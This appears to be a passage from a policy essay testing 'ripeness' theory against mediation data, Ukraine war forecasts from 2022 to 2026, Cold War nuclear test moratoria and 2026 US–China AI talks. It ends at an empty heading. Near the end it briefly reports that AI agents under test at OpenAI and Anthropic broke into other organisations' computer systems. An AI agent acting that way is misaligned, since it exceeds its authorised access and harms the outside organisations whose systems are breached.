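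An imaginary model, by comparison, might give an alarm in 80 percent of the months with mediation and in 10 percent of the months without it. On the same data, it would give about 349 correct alarms and 1,221 false ones. Its overall accuracy would be only 90 percent, lower than the accuracy of always predicting no mediation. But mediation would follow 22 percent of its alarms, compared with 3.4 percent of all months. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 8, which is much more useful to a forecaster than the accuracy figure.

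*Will We See Helping Hands?* (Clayton and Gleditsch, 2014) reports the clearest test on held-out cases. Clayton and Gleditsch built a model from features that earlier research had linked to mediation in civil wars, then tested its predictions on cases outside the data used to build it. Clayton wrote in a thesis containing an earlier version of the work that the model performed "relatively well". It was good at predicting when mediation would occur, but notably worse at predicting how it would end. Clayton and Gleditsch suggest that conditions visible in advance affect whether the parties accept a mediator, while the outcome depends largely on things the parties keep private and on how mediation changes them.

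Inferring a settlement from the start of talks is risky, as the record of past mediation shows. DeRouen and colleagues classify only about 24 percent of mediation efforts as unsuccessful, but they count ceasefires and procedural agreements as successes. According to figures Clayton cites, 29 percent of civil conflict episodes between 1946 and 2003 had mediation, and 41 percent of those, or about 12 percent of all episodes, reached a sustainable settlement. A forecaster who correctly predicted every case of mediation but expected each to end in a lasting agreement would have been wrong about most of the outcomes.

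## Judgements of ripeness made before the outcome was known

Even researchers who test a model on held-out cases usually study wars that ended before they began work. A diplomat or scholar who calls a conflict ripe while the fighting continues has no outcome to look at. She can't date the stalemate to suit the start of talks, because there are no talks yet, and once she has published her judgement she can't quietly drop the case if it turns out badly. Such a judgement answers the charge of hindsight better than any later history, provided that readers can tell afterwards whether it was right. For that it needs three things:

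- a stated indicator, meaning evidence that other people could check at the time
- a time limit
- an outcome that would count against it

An analyst might write that both armies have launched failed offensives this year, that she expects settlement talks by June, and that she will have been wrong if none begin by then. Her judgement passes all three tests, whereas "the conflict is ripening" passes none. If no talks begin by June, her forecast is wrong, but this does not refute Zartman's theory.

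### Baker and Holbrooke on Yugoslavia

In June 1991, James Baker told President Bush that serious dialogue in Yugoslavia would have to wait until the parties felt more urgency and danger. He had named an indicator, but he called it a "gut feeling", did not say how he had judged it, and set no time limit. Serious talks in a calm Yugoslavia would have counted against him, but war broke out within days. He was right on the narrow question of whether dialogue was about to start.

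Richard Holbrooke still called this a crucial misreading. Both men had long experience of diplomacy and thought that timing mattered, yet they disagreed about the same moment. Baker could point out that no dialogue took place, but Holbrooke could answer that a government which expects no dialogue will not try hard to start one, and so helps to make its own forecast come true. Nobody can test whether a greater effort in 1991 would have worked. Zartman mentions a similar worry among other scholars that officials may misuse ripeness as an excuse for inaction. The war soon brought plenty of urgency and danger, but a settlement in Bosnia took more than four years, so Baker's indicator was a poor guide to when talks would succeed.

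Holbrooke's own judgement in October 1995 looks better. He compared the battlefield to a tennis ball at the top of its flight and thought the equilibrium "had arrived, or was about to." The parties reached the Dayton settlement the next month. But he published those words in 1998, and they are vague enough to fit any of several weeks. He was also the mediator, working to bring about the result he expected.

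A remark in the *New York Times* of 9 August 1995, which Zartman quotes, is stronger evidence because it appeared before the talks. A State Department official said that it was a good time to try again because the Serbs were "on the run a bit" and this would not last forever. The official gave an indicator and at least hinted at a time limit, and negotiations followed that autumn. However, the official described one side in retreat rather than a deadlock.

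### Ukraine from 2022 to 2024

Commentators have applied the idea of ripeness to the war in Ukraine since shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Richard Haass, whose definition of ripeness Zartman had criticised, was among the first. In *From War of Choice to War of Perseverance*, Haass (2022) thought battlefield losses, sanctions and protests at home were each unlikely to make Vladimir Putin negotiate seriously, and in mid-March he called a negotiated peace "a long shot".

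By the end of that month, negotiators in Istanbul were apparently close to a deal. Ukraine would have become neutral in return for security guarantees, and Russia would have withdrawn to the lines it held before the invasion (Harpviken, 2023, *Is the Time Ripe for Peace Diplomacy Regarding Ukraine?*). The talks then collapsed, which Harpviken attributes to reports of Russian war crimes. *Unfulfillable Promise*, a memo by Malyarenko and Wolff (2024) for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, adds that Western arms and Russia's retreat from Kyiv had strengthened Ukraine's position.

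Haass was right that there would be no peace, but if the talks were serious, they are a problem for Zartman's theory. Haass, an experienced analyst, had just judged the war unripe, and serious talks in an unripe war are the only combination the theory rules out. A defender could reply that both sides did briefly feel trapped, since Russia had failed to take Kyiv and Ukraine was fighting for its existence, or that Russia was never serious. Either reply may be true, but both rely on a judgement made after the event.

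After the Istanbul talks, Putin reportedly told Italy's prime minister that conditions for a ceasefire were "not yet ripe". *On Ripeness Theory*, a commentary that The OWP published on 29 April 2022, quoted this remark and concluded that the war was hurting both sides but was too fluid to be a stalemate. When a leader who can stop a war calls it unripe, he is announcing that he intends to go on fighting, so Putin's remark was not really a forecast.

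Later that year two specialists applied the same concept and reached opposite conclusions. In *The Time to Negotiate Peace in Ukraine Is Now*, written soon after the Kerch bridge was bombed in October 2022, Rubenstein argued that a mutually hurting stalemate already existed because the two armies were evenly matched and losses were mounting. He knew that both sides were refusing to negotiate, but thought such refusals often come just before the best time for talks. If a refusal can be a sign of ripeness, almost nothing the leaders say could be evidence against his judgement.

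In December the former American diplomat Daniel Serwer asked, in *So when is the right time to negotiate?* (2022), whether both sides were hurting and what alternatives they had not yet tried. He found little sign of ripeness because Ukraine was still advancing, both sides were escalating, and each was far from achieving even its minimum aims. He concluded that serious negotiations to end the war were "not on the horizon", and none took place for more than two years.

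Serwer expected some talks in the meantime, since Russia and Ukraine had already agreed to let some Ukrainian grain leave by sea. Malyarenko and Wolff observe that the deals on grain and prisoners had little to do with a hurting stalemate, because they did not affect each side's core interests. Forecasters should therefore consider how much an AI agreement would require of each side before assuming that it needs a ripe moment.

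Jonathan Powell, who led Britain's negotiations in Northern Ireland, came closer to a testable forecast. In *Ukraine must fight the war but plan for peace*, Powell (2023) wrote in January that the time was wrong because both sides still expected to win and neither leader had political room to compromise. He named signs to watch for, such as Putin appointing a negotiator he trusted or approaching Washington privately. He also saw "a good chance" of an opportunity for talks within a year. At about the same time, Haass, quoted in Project Syndicate's *Everything Flows in Ukraine*, called conditions "far from ripe for diplomacy" and expected a "dismal, not decisive" year.

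Haass was closer to being right. Ukraine's 2023 offensive recaptured little territory, and no settlement talks followed. Powell might reply that he had only given a good chance, not a certainty, or that an opportunity arose and nobody took it. Either reply would be fair, so Powell's forecast was hard to prove wrong even though it had a time limit.

In November 2023 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, told *The Economist* that the war had reached a stalemate. Barkan's *It's Time to Negotiate With Russia* (2023) used the admission to argue for diplomacy. But President Volodymyr Zelensky denied that there was a stalemate, and one of his aides rebuked the general. Stedman's work on Zimbabwe suggests that the military's perception matters most, so Zaluzhny's statement should have been a strong sign that talks were coming, but it wasn't. Harpviken had warned that same month that a war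 can look deadlocked without its leaders admitting it.

Of these forecasts, Malyarenko and Wolff's comes closest to passing the three tests. In January 2024 they judged that neither side could win, that each had the resources to stop the other from winning, and that both were trying to keep the stalemate bearable. They expected neither side to publicly commit to a ceasefire or give up its maximum demands over the next six months. Putin did offer a ceasefire that June, but only if Ukraine withdrew from four regions and stopped trying to join NATO. Those were maximum demands, so the forecast was still correct.

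### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Person (2025), in *Why Ukraine Shouldn’t Negotiate with Putin*, wrote in January that the war was nowhere near ripe for a peace agreement "or even short-term ceasefire". He drew more on bargaining theory than on Zartman, arguing that Ukraine's sovereignty could not be divided and that neither side could trust the other to keep a deal. In February President Trump opened talks with Putin, and in March Russia and Ukraine had a truce limited to energy targets. Person was right about the peace agreement, but he was wrong about the ceasefire if a truce covering one kind of target counts as one.

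Vansu and Suhail (2025), in *From Stalemate to Stability*, concluded that the war in Ukraine had not reached a full hurting stalemate by April, because Russia still hoped to annex territory and Ukraine still counted on Western support. One of their indicators seems to have the wrong sign, even though it could be checked. They report that Russia's economy shrank by 4.1 percent in 2024, but Graham (2025), in *The Time to End the War in Ukraine Is Now*, describes two years of growth above 4 percent before the economy stalled, and Russia's official figures also show growth.

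Ukrainian opinion was a clearer signal. According to *The Ukraine War Prospect*, 73 percent of Ukrainians in 2022 wanted to fight until they had recovered all lost territory, but, by July 2025, 69 percent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. A slight majority still opposed giving up land, however, and Putin did not go on to change his position to a comparable degree.

In December 2025, Thomas Graham, who once handled Russia policy on the US National Security Council, made the boldest claim, writing that the time was "ripe for a resolution of the conflict in the coming months". By his account, Russia had taken 1 percent of Ukraine's territory that year at a cost of more than 200,000 dead and wounded, and Ukraine was struggling to man its front line. He also saw the outline of a deal, with a ceasefire along the front and an armed but neutral Ukraine. He conceded that both governments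 vigorously denied this, but in Zartman's theory a way out exists only if the parties perceive one.

A year later the war was still going on. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* reports that Russia's spring offensive failed in 2026 and that Ukraine recaptured some ground. It also casts doubt on Graham's claim that Ukraine had nothing to gain by waiting. By the end of November, Graham thought the two sides would struggle to narrow their differences soon, according to Soha's *Why Is Peace Still Out of Reach?* (2026).

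Graham might have been nearly right. The president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, says that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had agreed on a demilitarised zone and a halt to the fighting, but that the plan collapsed after an alleged drone attack on Putin's residence on 29 December 2025. Soha relays this account, but Lukashenko is Putin's ally and nobody has confirmed it. The draft agreement that Zelensky published six days before the alleged attack still left control of territory unresolved. If Lukashenko is telling the truth, Graham spotted a ripe moment that the parties lost. But there may have been no such moment, and the absence of peace is consistent with both possibilities.

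American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10–11 November 2026 after an eight-month break. Glavred's *Trump is hurrying to make peace by January, Putin demands Donbas* (2026) attributes the break to the war with Iran. Afterwards Davyd Arakhamia, a Ukrainian negotiator, said a deal was possible before the new year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). Zelensky was willing to stop fighting along the current front line, but the Kremlin had rejected a temporary ceasefire in October, as Sputnik's *Russia Needs Lasting Peace in Ukraine, Ceasefire Alone Won't Do* (2026) reported. On 25 November a Russian deputy foreign minister said the next round still had no date, according to Report.az's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026). Russia kept bombing Ukraine's energy system, with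 79 attacks in one week.

Zartman's theory covers only serious negotiations, but two senior members of the US government disagreed during these peace talks about whether they were serious. On 2 December, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner described "very, very positive progress" on security guarantees. The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious about peace (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*).

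### Did the judgements beat a simple forecast?

Most of these judgements fall short of at least one test:

| Judgement | Time limit | What would count against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haass, March 2022: peace a long shot | None | A settlement | No settlement, though talks came close |
| Serwer, December 2022: not ripe | None | Serious talks soon afterwards | None for over two years |
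| Powell, January 2023: good chance of an opportunity | One year | Unclear | No settlement talks |
| Malyarenko and Wolff, January 2024: no commitment to a ceasefire | Six months | Either side committing to one | Only an offer with maximum demands attached |
| Person, January 2025: not ripe even for a short ceasefire | None | A ceasefire | A truce on energy targets |
| Graham, December 2025: ripe | "Coming months" | No settlement, though he made success depend on American skill | War continued |

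Other claims are too vague to score. FPRI's *Let's Make a Deal* (2023) cites Henry Kissinger's view that the time for a negotiated peace was approaching. The Quincy Institute's *The Diplomatic Path to a Secure Ukraine*, written around the war's second anniversary, warned of Ukraine's "eventual collapse". Ukraine has not collapsed, but the warning gave no date by which it would.

A forecaster who knew nothing about ripeness could have predicted each year that the war would continue. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project on Russia, wars between states that last more than a year go on to last more than a decade on average. If such a war has about nine years left and is equally likely to end in any of them, its chance of ending in a given year is about 11 percent. A few very long wars may inflate the average, so the true chance could be higher. But even at 25 percent, she would have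 predicted continued war every February from 2023, and she would have been right in each of the three full years since.

Analysts who called the war unripe gave the same answer as this simple forecast, so they did no better than it. Those who called it ripe did worse. The Brier score can measure the difference. It is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. In a year when the war continues, an 11 percent forecast that it will end scores 0.01 and a 60 percent forecast scores 0.36. None of the analysts gave a number, so 60 percent is only a guess at what they meant by "ripe" or "a good chance".

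Ripeness judgements could still prove useful in the year the war ends. If that were the fifth year of forecasting, a forecaster who said 11 percent every year would have an average Brier score of 0.17, while one who said 5 percent for four years and then 60 percent in the fifth would average 0.03, which is better. The second forecaster would have to raise her estimate in the right year, though, and several people have already judged the war ripe too early. Rubenstein called for talks in autumn 2022, The Nation's *Advocates for Negotiations to End the Ukraine War Need to Come Out* declared the time ripe during the 2023 offensive, and Graham did so in December 2025. With so many attempts, someone will probably have called the war ripe shortly before it ends, and will look perceptive whether or not the concept helped.

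Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are harder to beat than the simple forecast, because their users update their probabilities as news arrives. A ripeness judgement would add something only if it improved on the platform's probability for the same event on the same day. To test this, analysts would have to give a probability and a deadline, which the writers on Ukraine did not do.

These judgements are not a systematic sample of what people wrote about Ukraine, so the share that proved right is weak evidence of how accurate such judgements are in general. They also all concern one war. Person and Serwer both stress that Putin alone decides for Russia. If he has been determined to fight on throughout, several correct forecasts of continued war amount to a single correct judgement about his intentions.

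## Arms control talks held during a pause

An AI treaty would restrain a competition between governments that are not fighting each other, so arms control is a closer comparison than peace talks over Ukraine or El Salvador. The nuclear powers have several times stopped testing weapons while they negotiated. At other times they have refused to stop because they thought pressure would get them better terms.

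In an arms race, a hurting stalemate would mean that each side thinks more weapons won't give it a lasting lead and finds the race too costly or dangerous to bear. A pause relieves only some of that pain. It saves money, and a halt to above-ground tests ends the fallout, but each side still faces its rival's existing weapons. Cheating is also a greater worry than in most peace talks, because people notice when soldiers break a ceasefire but may never find a secret laboratory. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against binding agreements on AI, cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme.

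### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of fallout grew, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect most underground explosions and all but the smallest ones in the air. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October, and all three powers stopped testing after a last burst of tests.

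Little of this looks like a hurting stalemate. American officials who favoured testing thought that it kept the United States ahead, and Eisenhower cared largely about world opinion. He had told his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". A forecaster applying Zartman's theory in 1958 would have expected no serious negotiations. Yet the two sides negotiated for years, and for a time the Soviets dropped their demand for a veto over inspections. By spring 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be suspended. Zartman could reply that fallout was the pain his theory requires, but it hurt the two governments mainly through public opinion and made neither feel stuck.

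The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension, and hoped to do so at a summit in Paris in May 1960. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

The fallout stopped during the pause, but generals on both sides pressed to resume testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the moratorium was delaying new weapons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its arms control records. Khrushchev gave way first, and on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume testing. A Soviet negotiator later explained that the Soviet Union could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons development.

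The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says that public alarm at fallout from the renewed tests, not the earlier pause, forced the negotiations. In favour of this view, Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow rejected a February 1960 American proposal, made during the moratorium, for a treaty that would begin by banning atmospheric tests. But alarm at fallout put most pressure on elected governments, and it does not explain why Khrushchev kept refusing a limited ban for more than a year and a half after Soviet tests resumed.

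Neither the pause nor the renewed testing solved the problem of inspections. The United States lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would allow two or three at most. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Fearon describes this motive for secrecy, and a pause does not remove it. In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and agreed in ten days to ban the rest. Both powers then made underground testing routine, so the treaty did little to slow the arms race.

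Supporters of later pauses have cited this one as a precedent. An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1983) recommended a moratorium on missiles and bombers like the one that "preceded the negotiation of the atmospheric test ban". However, the treaty also followed the largest burst of testing up to that time.

### Did agreement need the Cuban Missile Crisis?

McGuire explains the 1963 treaty differently. He writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within about nine months, the two governments had signed the test ban and a hotline agreement. He thinks the crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility that China's leaders lack because they never went through anything similar.

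The leaders' letters support him. As the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy hoped for real progress "as we step back from danger". Both men wrote before anyone knew that talks would succeed, so hindsight did not shape their words. Zartman's theory also fits, since he regards a narrowly avoided catastrophe as one of the best openings for negotiation.

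The timing fits less well. The treaty closely followed a draft that the United States and Britain had written in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring 1963, about seven months after the crisis. By then he was quarrelling openly with China. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing.

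Kennedy also made a small unilateral pause, promising in a speech on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. In the same speech he announced that the three powers would hold new talks in Moscow, so his promise did not cause those talks, though it may have helped them succeed.

The Antarctic Treaty is a possible counterexample to McGuire's claim. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in December 1959, during the test moratorium and nearly three years before the Cuban crisis. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and lets the original parties inspect one another's stations at any time. The Soviet Union therefore accepted a kind of inspection in Antarctica that it refused on its own territory.

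McGuire could answer that these were not nuclear negotiations and that neither side gave up anything it wanted, since neither had weapons in Antarctica. That is a reasonable defence of his sentence, but it means the sentence supports a narrower claim. Rivals can evidently agree on limits and inspections without a prior crisis when they have to give up little. The Limited Test Ban Treaty is weak evidence on whether they need a crisis before they will give up more, because it left both sides free to test underground.

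Crises also damaged the same negotiations twice. The U-2 affair ended the best chance of a treaty in 1960, and the moratorium collapsed during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Later agreements, including the first strategic arms limits in 1972, came without a new scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire could reply that the memory of Cuba still influenced negotiators ten years later, but that would make his claim very hard to refute. The Cuban crisis probably helped in 1963, but the record does not show that agreement required a crisis.

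### NATO's missiles and the nuclear freeze

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from the end of 1983 and meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on such weapons. According to the historian Stephan Kieninger, the premise was that lasting arms control had to begin with a build-up. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that NATO cancel its missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs.

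In March 1982 Leonid Brezhnev offered a pause instead, announcing that he had stopped deploying SS-20 missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. Reagan's counsellor Edwin Meese compared the Soviets to a football team that leads 50 to nothing and wants to "freeze the score", according to a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

Many Americans wanted a wider pause. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* reports an April 1982 poll in which 74 percent of respondents supported a mutual, verifiable freeze. That August the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes, but it passed a heavily amended one in May 1983.

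In a speech on 31 March 1983, published as *Remarks by President Reagan*, Reagan objected that a freeze would "reduce Soviet incentives to negotiate for real reductions", because the Soviets would already have what they wanted, a halt while they were ahead. He said they would have a reason to accept equal, lower levels only if they saw that the West was determined to modernise its forces. McGuire's case for chip controls has the same structure. In Zartman's terms, Reagan was saying that a freeze would end any Soviet sense of being stuck, but he did not say what stalemate would hurt the United States.

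Supporters of the freeze answered that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so there was no advantage to lock in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) put the count at about 9,000 American warheads and 7,000 Soviet ones. In reply to the argument about incentives, it endorsed having each side offer a freeze in return for a freeze, and later reductions in return for reductions. It predicted that the freeze would be a five-year "negotiator's pause", ending with a review that would press both governments to agree on cuts.

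The freeze campaign also reversed Reagan's argument, saying in a statement quoted by the Texas Observer (1982) that new American weapons would encourage Moscow to build a new generation of its own. *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), records a related complaint that building weapons as bargaining chips wastes money or makes reductions harder.

The reply about like-for-like trades works well for long-range weapons, because a freeze would have left each side with thousands of warheads to bargain away. It works badly for the missiles in Europe, where NATO had nothing comparable to the SS-20 and so would have had no missiles of that class to trade under a freeze.

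A government's view of a freeze also depended on whether it felt behind. In 1964 the United States proposed a partial freeze on strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused because a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1982 the Soviets were proposing freezes and an American president was refusing them for the same reason. Moscow's explanation for resuming tests in 1961 fits this pattern. A mutual pause is hard to agree on, or to keep, when one government believes it is behind and can still catch up.

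NATO's pressure at first stopped the negotiations. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons, and talks did not resume until March 1985. In 1984 an analyst could have called the walkout a resistant reaction, or argued that the Soviet campaign to block the missiles had failed and Moscow would soon feel stuck. Zartman's theory does not show which reading was right.

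### Gorbachev's test moratorium and the INF Treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader the day before the talks resumed. That summer he announced a unilateral halt to nuclear tests, starting on 6 August 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* describes how he kept extending the halt, even after an American test in April 1986 that was supposed to end it. By that December, the United States had carried out 24 tests during the Soviet pause, by Moscow's count. A Soviet statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986) warned that the country could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely". The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

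The pause did not lead to a test ban. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in December 1985 that American inspectors would be welcome if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, began to listen, but it still refused to stop testing. Instead, a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985) repeated an invitation for Soviet experts to come and measure an American test.

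Ripeness theory would have predicted this refusal. The United States was developing new weapons and did not feel stuck, and the Soviet pause took away what little pressure Soviet testing had put on it. Gorbachev applied political pressure instead. American government analysts at FBIS (1986) thought he had designed one of his announcements mainly for Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. The pause did produce a modest step on verification. In 1986, Soviet scientists let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install earthquake monitors near the main Soviet test site.

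The talks on missiles went better. Gorbachev had tied a deal on intermediate-range missiles to limits on long-range weapons and on Reagan's planned missile defences. On the day Soviet tests resumed, he told the Politburo that the Geneva talks were "coming to a dead end", and the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20 missiles out of the package (National Security Archive, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, 1987). Two days later Gorbachev publicly offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

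Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (Brookings, 2016). The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

Gorbachev's private remark is the sort of evidence Zartman asks for, since a leader admitted an impasse before it ended. But he was describing the two-year-old negotiations, not the arms race. The theory fits the American side less well, since there is little sign that the Americans felt trapped. *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty* mentions anti-nuclear protests and the Iran-Contra scandal as pressures on Reagan, but these gave him domestic reasons to want a success rather than convincing him that the United States could not continue the arms race.

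Supporters of pressure can cite the fact that, after NATO deployed its missiles, Gorbachev accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981. But the missiles had been in Europe since 1983 without producing a deal, and Gorbachev had since come to power with a struggling economy and a desire to spend less on arms. He also did not always need a trade to make cuts. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking NATO for a matching cut.

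Historians have also stressed reassurance. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) argues that Reagan's goodwill and evident wish to negotiate persuaded Gorbachev that it was safe to continue. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev's European Gamble* (1987) offered a less friendly interpretation, suggesting that Gorbachev hoped to turn European opinion against NATO's remaining nuclear weapons.

These explanations are compatible. NATO's missiles probably determined what the two sides could trade, and Gorbachev's accession probably determined when the Soviet Union would agree to trade it. If so, the same missiles might only have prolonged the deadlock under another Soviet leader. The treaty therefore shows that a government can refuse to pause and still get an agreement, but it does not show that a freeze would have prevented one. Gorbachev's moratorium may have increased Western trust in him, but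 he ended it just as he made the concession that led to the treaty.

### The test ban talks of 1994–96

As the Cold War ended, most of the nuclear powers stopped testing one after another. Gorbachev announced a new Soviet halt in October 1991, which Russia continued, and France followed in April 1992. That autumn Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests, and President Clinton extended it in 1993. Britain had to stop as well because it used the American test site, but China continued testing.

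Talks on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in January 1994. France broke its pause in September 1995 and carried out six tests amid worldwide protests before stopping for good. China held its last test on 29 July 1996. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, and all five of these powers signed it.

The test ban talks are the clearest case of serious negotiations without a hurting stalemate. None of the five nuclear powers was stuck in a painful race by 1994, and the moratoria had reduced the pressure further, so Zartman's theory would have predicted no serious negotiations. But the powers had something to gain by negotiating. They wanted other countries to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was due for renewal in 1995, and in return they promised to finish the test ban by 1996. Zartman might call this a mutually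 enticing opportunity, or he might say that his theory doesn't apply because powers at peace have no conflict to ripen. In the second case, the theory may not apply to an AI treaty either.

China's behaviour supports both sides of the argument about pausing. It continued to test while its rivals held back, as critics of a unilateral pause would expect. But it also took part in the talks and signed the treaty, so its rivals' restraint had not removed its interest in a deal. China may have finished the tests it needed before signing.

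The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. India and Pakistan, which had not signed it, tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### How little the cases can settle

The three test pauses do not point one way. The first ended without a treaty, although one followed two years later. The second brought no test ban, and the third accompanied talks that produced one. A short calculation shows how little a forecaster can learn from this. Suppose that if pauses help, each has a 50 percent chance of leading to a treaty, and if they hinder, each has a 20 percent chance. The likelihood ratio then depends almost entirely on what she counts as success:

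| What counts as success | Successes among three pauses | Likelihood ratio for "pauses help" |
|---|---|---|
| A test treaty signed during the pause that later entered into force | 0 | 0.24 |
| Any test treaty signed during the pause | 1 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus the 1963 treaty as a late result of the 1958–61 talks | 2 | 3.9 |

The 50 and 20 percent figures are invented, but all three ways of counting are defensible, and their results range from evidence against pauses to evidence for them. The calculation also wrongly treats the cases as independent. Negotiators in the 1990s built on the science of detecting nuclear tests that others had begun developing in Geneva in 1958.

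Even with an agreed way of counting, the effect of the pauses is hard to separate from other causes that changed at the same time. The Cuban crisis and the Sino-Soviet split came before the 1963 treaty, Gorbachev took power before the INF Treaty, and the Cold War ended before the comprehensive ban. Governments also tend to pause when they already want an agreement, so that wish may produce both the pause and the treaty. Greig and Diehl faced a similar problem with peacekeepers, but they had hundreds of months of data from many conflicts. The comparison here has only three pauses, all centred on the same two governments.

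A halt to nuclear tests was also a smaller sacrifice than an AI pause would be. Governments that stopped testing kept their arsenals, and seismographs and air samples could reveal most violations. Companies that stopped training new AI systems would lose income, and their rivals would find it harder to confirm that they had stopped. These cases should therefore barely change a forecaster's estimate of whether an AI pause would help or hinder a treaty. They give her better reason to ask whether either government thinks it is behind, and whether each could verify that the other was keeping its promises.

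## AI pauses and US–China talks in 2026

Between July and November 2026, American AI companies paused some of their training, and the United States and China opened a formal dialogue on AI. A forecaster can therefore examine the argument about restraint using evidence from AI itself instead of an analogy to nuclear tests. However, these events are only one case, and both governments have kept most of their discussions private.

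### From the May summit to the September dialogue

The two governments had tried an AI dialogue once before, in Geneva in 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks made little progress, but the two governments did agree that year that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

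AI was on the agenda again when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May 2026. By then the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

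Both companies paused training on their new models. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that they had largely restarted by early September, after strengthening their internal safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but neither adopted a formal pause to slow the industry as a whole. In September Amodei published his essay calling for slower development.

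Governments were more cautious. Asked on 7 September about reports of a coming AI dialogue, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in communication (Shao and Feng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: China and the US Remain in Communication on AI*). The next day Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, nevertheless led a first session on AI later that month, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).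 It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the technology AI.

The agreement left the main details open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

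### The November summit and the next session

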